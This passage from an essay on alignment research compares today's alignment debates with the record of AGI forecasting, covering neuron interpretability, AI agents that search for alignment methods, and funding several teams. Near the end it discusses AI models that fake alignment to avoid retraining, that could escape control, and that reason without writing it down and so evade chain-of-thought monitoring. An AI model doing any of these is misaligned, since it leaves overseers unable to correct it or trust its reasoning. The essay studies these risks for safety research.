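It is also unclear how useful readable neurons are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

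Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and Cammarata calls his own view a working hypothesis. The claim that neurons are "already clean" may prove too strong, but the earlier conclusion that they were a dead end was also too strong. Researchers based that conclusion on a few striking examples and weak tools, much as readers of *Perceptrons* judged all neural networks from proofs about simple ones.

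### What happened when AI agents searched for methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares alignment methods developed by AI agents with methods developed by 28 experienced researchers. The agents worked on ten failures that public tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests.

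The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. They also held up on a test the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

This suggests that where a failure has a good test, experts' opinions about which method will work are no longer much use compared with trying the methods. It doesn't show that the researchers had poor judgment, because an agent that can check a guess every half hour needs less of it, and picking the best of many attempts favours whoever makes the most. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they were measurable, and contrast them with harder tasks such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring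 the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". For problems without a good test, people still have to rely on expert judgment, and in the *TASTE* study safety researchers often disagreed about which proposals were good.

### Reasons to carry the AGI record over

The most disputed parts of alignment have had few decisive tests. No experiment on today's models can establish how a system much smarter than people will behave, just as no experiment in 2005 could have shown whether Novamente would reach AGI once complete.

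People also get attached to their own programmes. Alignment researchers build careers on particular methods, and laboratories that sell AI need some method to be good enough. Critics get attached to their positions too. Several reviewers of Barnett's post thought that MIRI's defenders had become defensive, and an institute that has told governments the problem cannot be solved in time would find it awkward to discover otherwise. These attachments are not evidence about who is right, but they make everyone's confidence a less reliable guide.

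A third resemblance is that the theories came before there were capable systems to study. Yudkowsky wrote about wishes in 2007 and MIRI began agent foundations in 2013, years before anyone had a capable language model. They had to guess what an advanced AI would be like, and many people in their circle pictured a powerful optimiser pursuing a precise goal written by programmers. Lenat and Goertzel also had to guess when they decided how much of a mind people would have to design by hand. Yudkowsky had long criticised Cyc and did not share Lenat's theory, but he too expected intelligence to have a structure people could write down and understand.

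### Reasons to keep the two apart

The best objection is that alignment researchers can now test some methods by training a real model with them and seeing what it does, which most AGI researchers of the 2000s could not do at any useful scale. The evidence against sparse autoencoders as detectors arrived in less than two years, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study got some of their evidence in half an hour. Where such tests exist, the right comparison is with computer vision after ImageNet, when researchers changed their minds within about a year.

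Someone who doubts that human feedback will control a superintelligence also has less to gain from that view than Pennachin and Goertzel had from thinking their own project, Novamente, had an excellent chance. The base rate usually favours pessimists too, since most proposed methods for anything difficult fail. The AGI record includes many sceptics who were right about particular projects, including nearly everyone who doubted Cyc.

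But sceptics did badly when they went from "this hasn't worked" to "nothing of this kind can work". Minsky and Papert made that leap about deeper networks, Lenat made it about learning from text, and interpretability researchers made a similar one about neurons. MIRI reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. This is one of the riskier kind of sceptical judgments because it covers every method ordinary people might devise, including ones nobody has thought of.

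A failure can also pass for a success more easily in alignment than in AGI, which weakens the comparison and should worry optimists. When AlexNet labelled a photograph correctly, it had done the task, but an alignment method can pass its test and still have failed. Shone and Dunlap looked at public attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models gave fewer right answers afterwards, as the developers had wanted, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

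### "This will work" and "this cannot work"

The AGI record, then, is a reason for less confidence in both directions. Imagine two experts on a new alignment method, one who is 90% sure that it will work and one who gives it 1%. A reader thinks that one in five methods like it succeeds, and decides to put equal weight on that base rate and on the expert. The estimates become

$$0.5\times 0.90+0.5\times 0.20=0.55 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times 0.01+0.5\times 0.20\approx 0.11.$$

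The weights and the base rate are made up, and a reader with good test results should use those instead. But the two corrections affect different decisions. Discounting the optimist is mainly a reason for caution about releasing systems. A company might release a powerful system if it were 90% sure that its safety method worked, though many people would call that reckless, and hardly anyone would defend a release at 55%. Discounting the pessimist is mainly a reason to keep doing research, since a funder might ignore a method with a 1% chance of working but pay for a trial of one with an 11% chance.

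Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky's warnings because his AGI forecasts failed should be equally skeptical of the laboratories' assurances. Doubts about his judgment are not evidence that anyone has solved alignment.

### Backing several teams

If nobody can reliably pick the right method, it makes sense to support more than one. Shane Legg made this case in a 2009 post on funding safe AGI. He had the impression that Yudkowsky's institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system. Legg thought this was betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and taking on new ones with new ideas. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team began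 to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The AGI record supports the first half of this plan, since a few funders kept neural network research going while it was unpopular. Legg's own guess about method was partly wrong, which also supports having the kind of fund he described. The second half is more doubtful because it leaves the hardest safety work until a dangerous system is close. One later reader compared the reasoning to the case for making viruses more infectious to study them.

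A portfolio of AGI projects could afford to be wrong nine times out of ten, because a failed project did no harm. A portfolio of alignment methods helps only if people notice the failures before they rely on them. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of finding a method that works, every working method passes the available tests, and a fraction $f$ of the failed ones pass too. The chance that a method which has passed really works is

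$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9f}.$$

If 5% of the methods that don't work pass the tests, a method that passes has a 69% chance of working. If half of them pass, the chance is only 18%. Funding more teams would make it more likely that a good method exists, but only better tests would raise the 18%.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book. They argue that people can test their ideas only on AI too weak to escape control, and that the ideas must then work the first time on AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that no sharp line separates the two kinds of AI. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages like that, with time to notice and fix problems. A commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour, such as pretending to be aligned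 to avoid retraining, may not appear until a system is capable enough to do it well.

There is recent evidence for both sides. Developers have noticed and corrected many failures in fairly powerful systems, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. However, failures may be getting harder to notice. One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team is now working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The value of backing many alignment methods at once depends a good deal on whether such tools improve faster than models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning.
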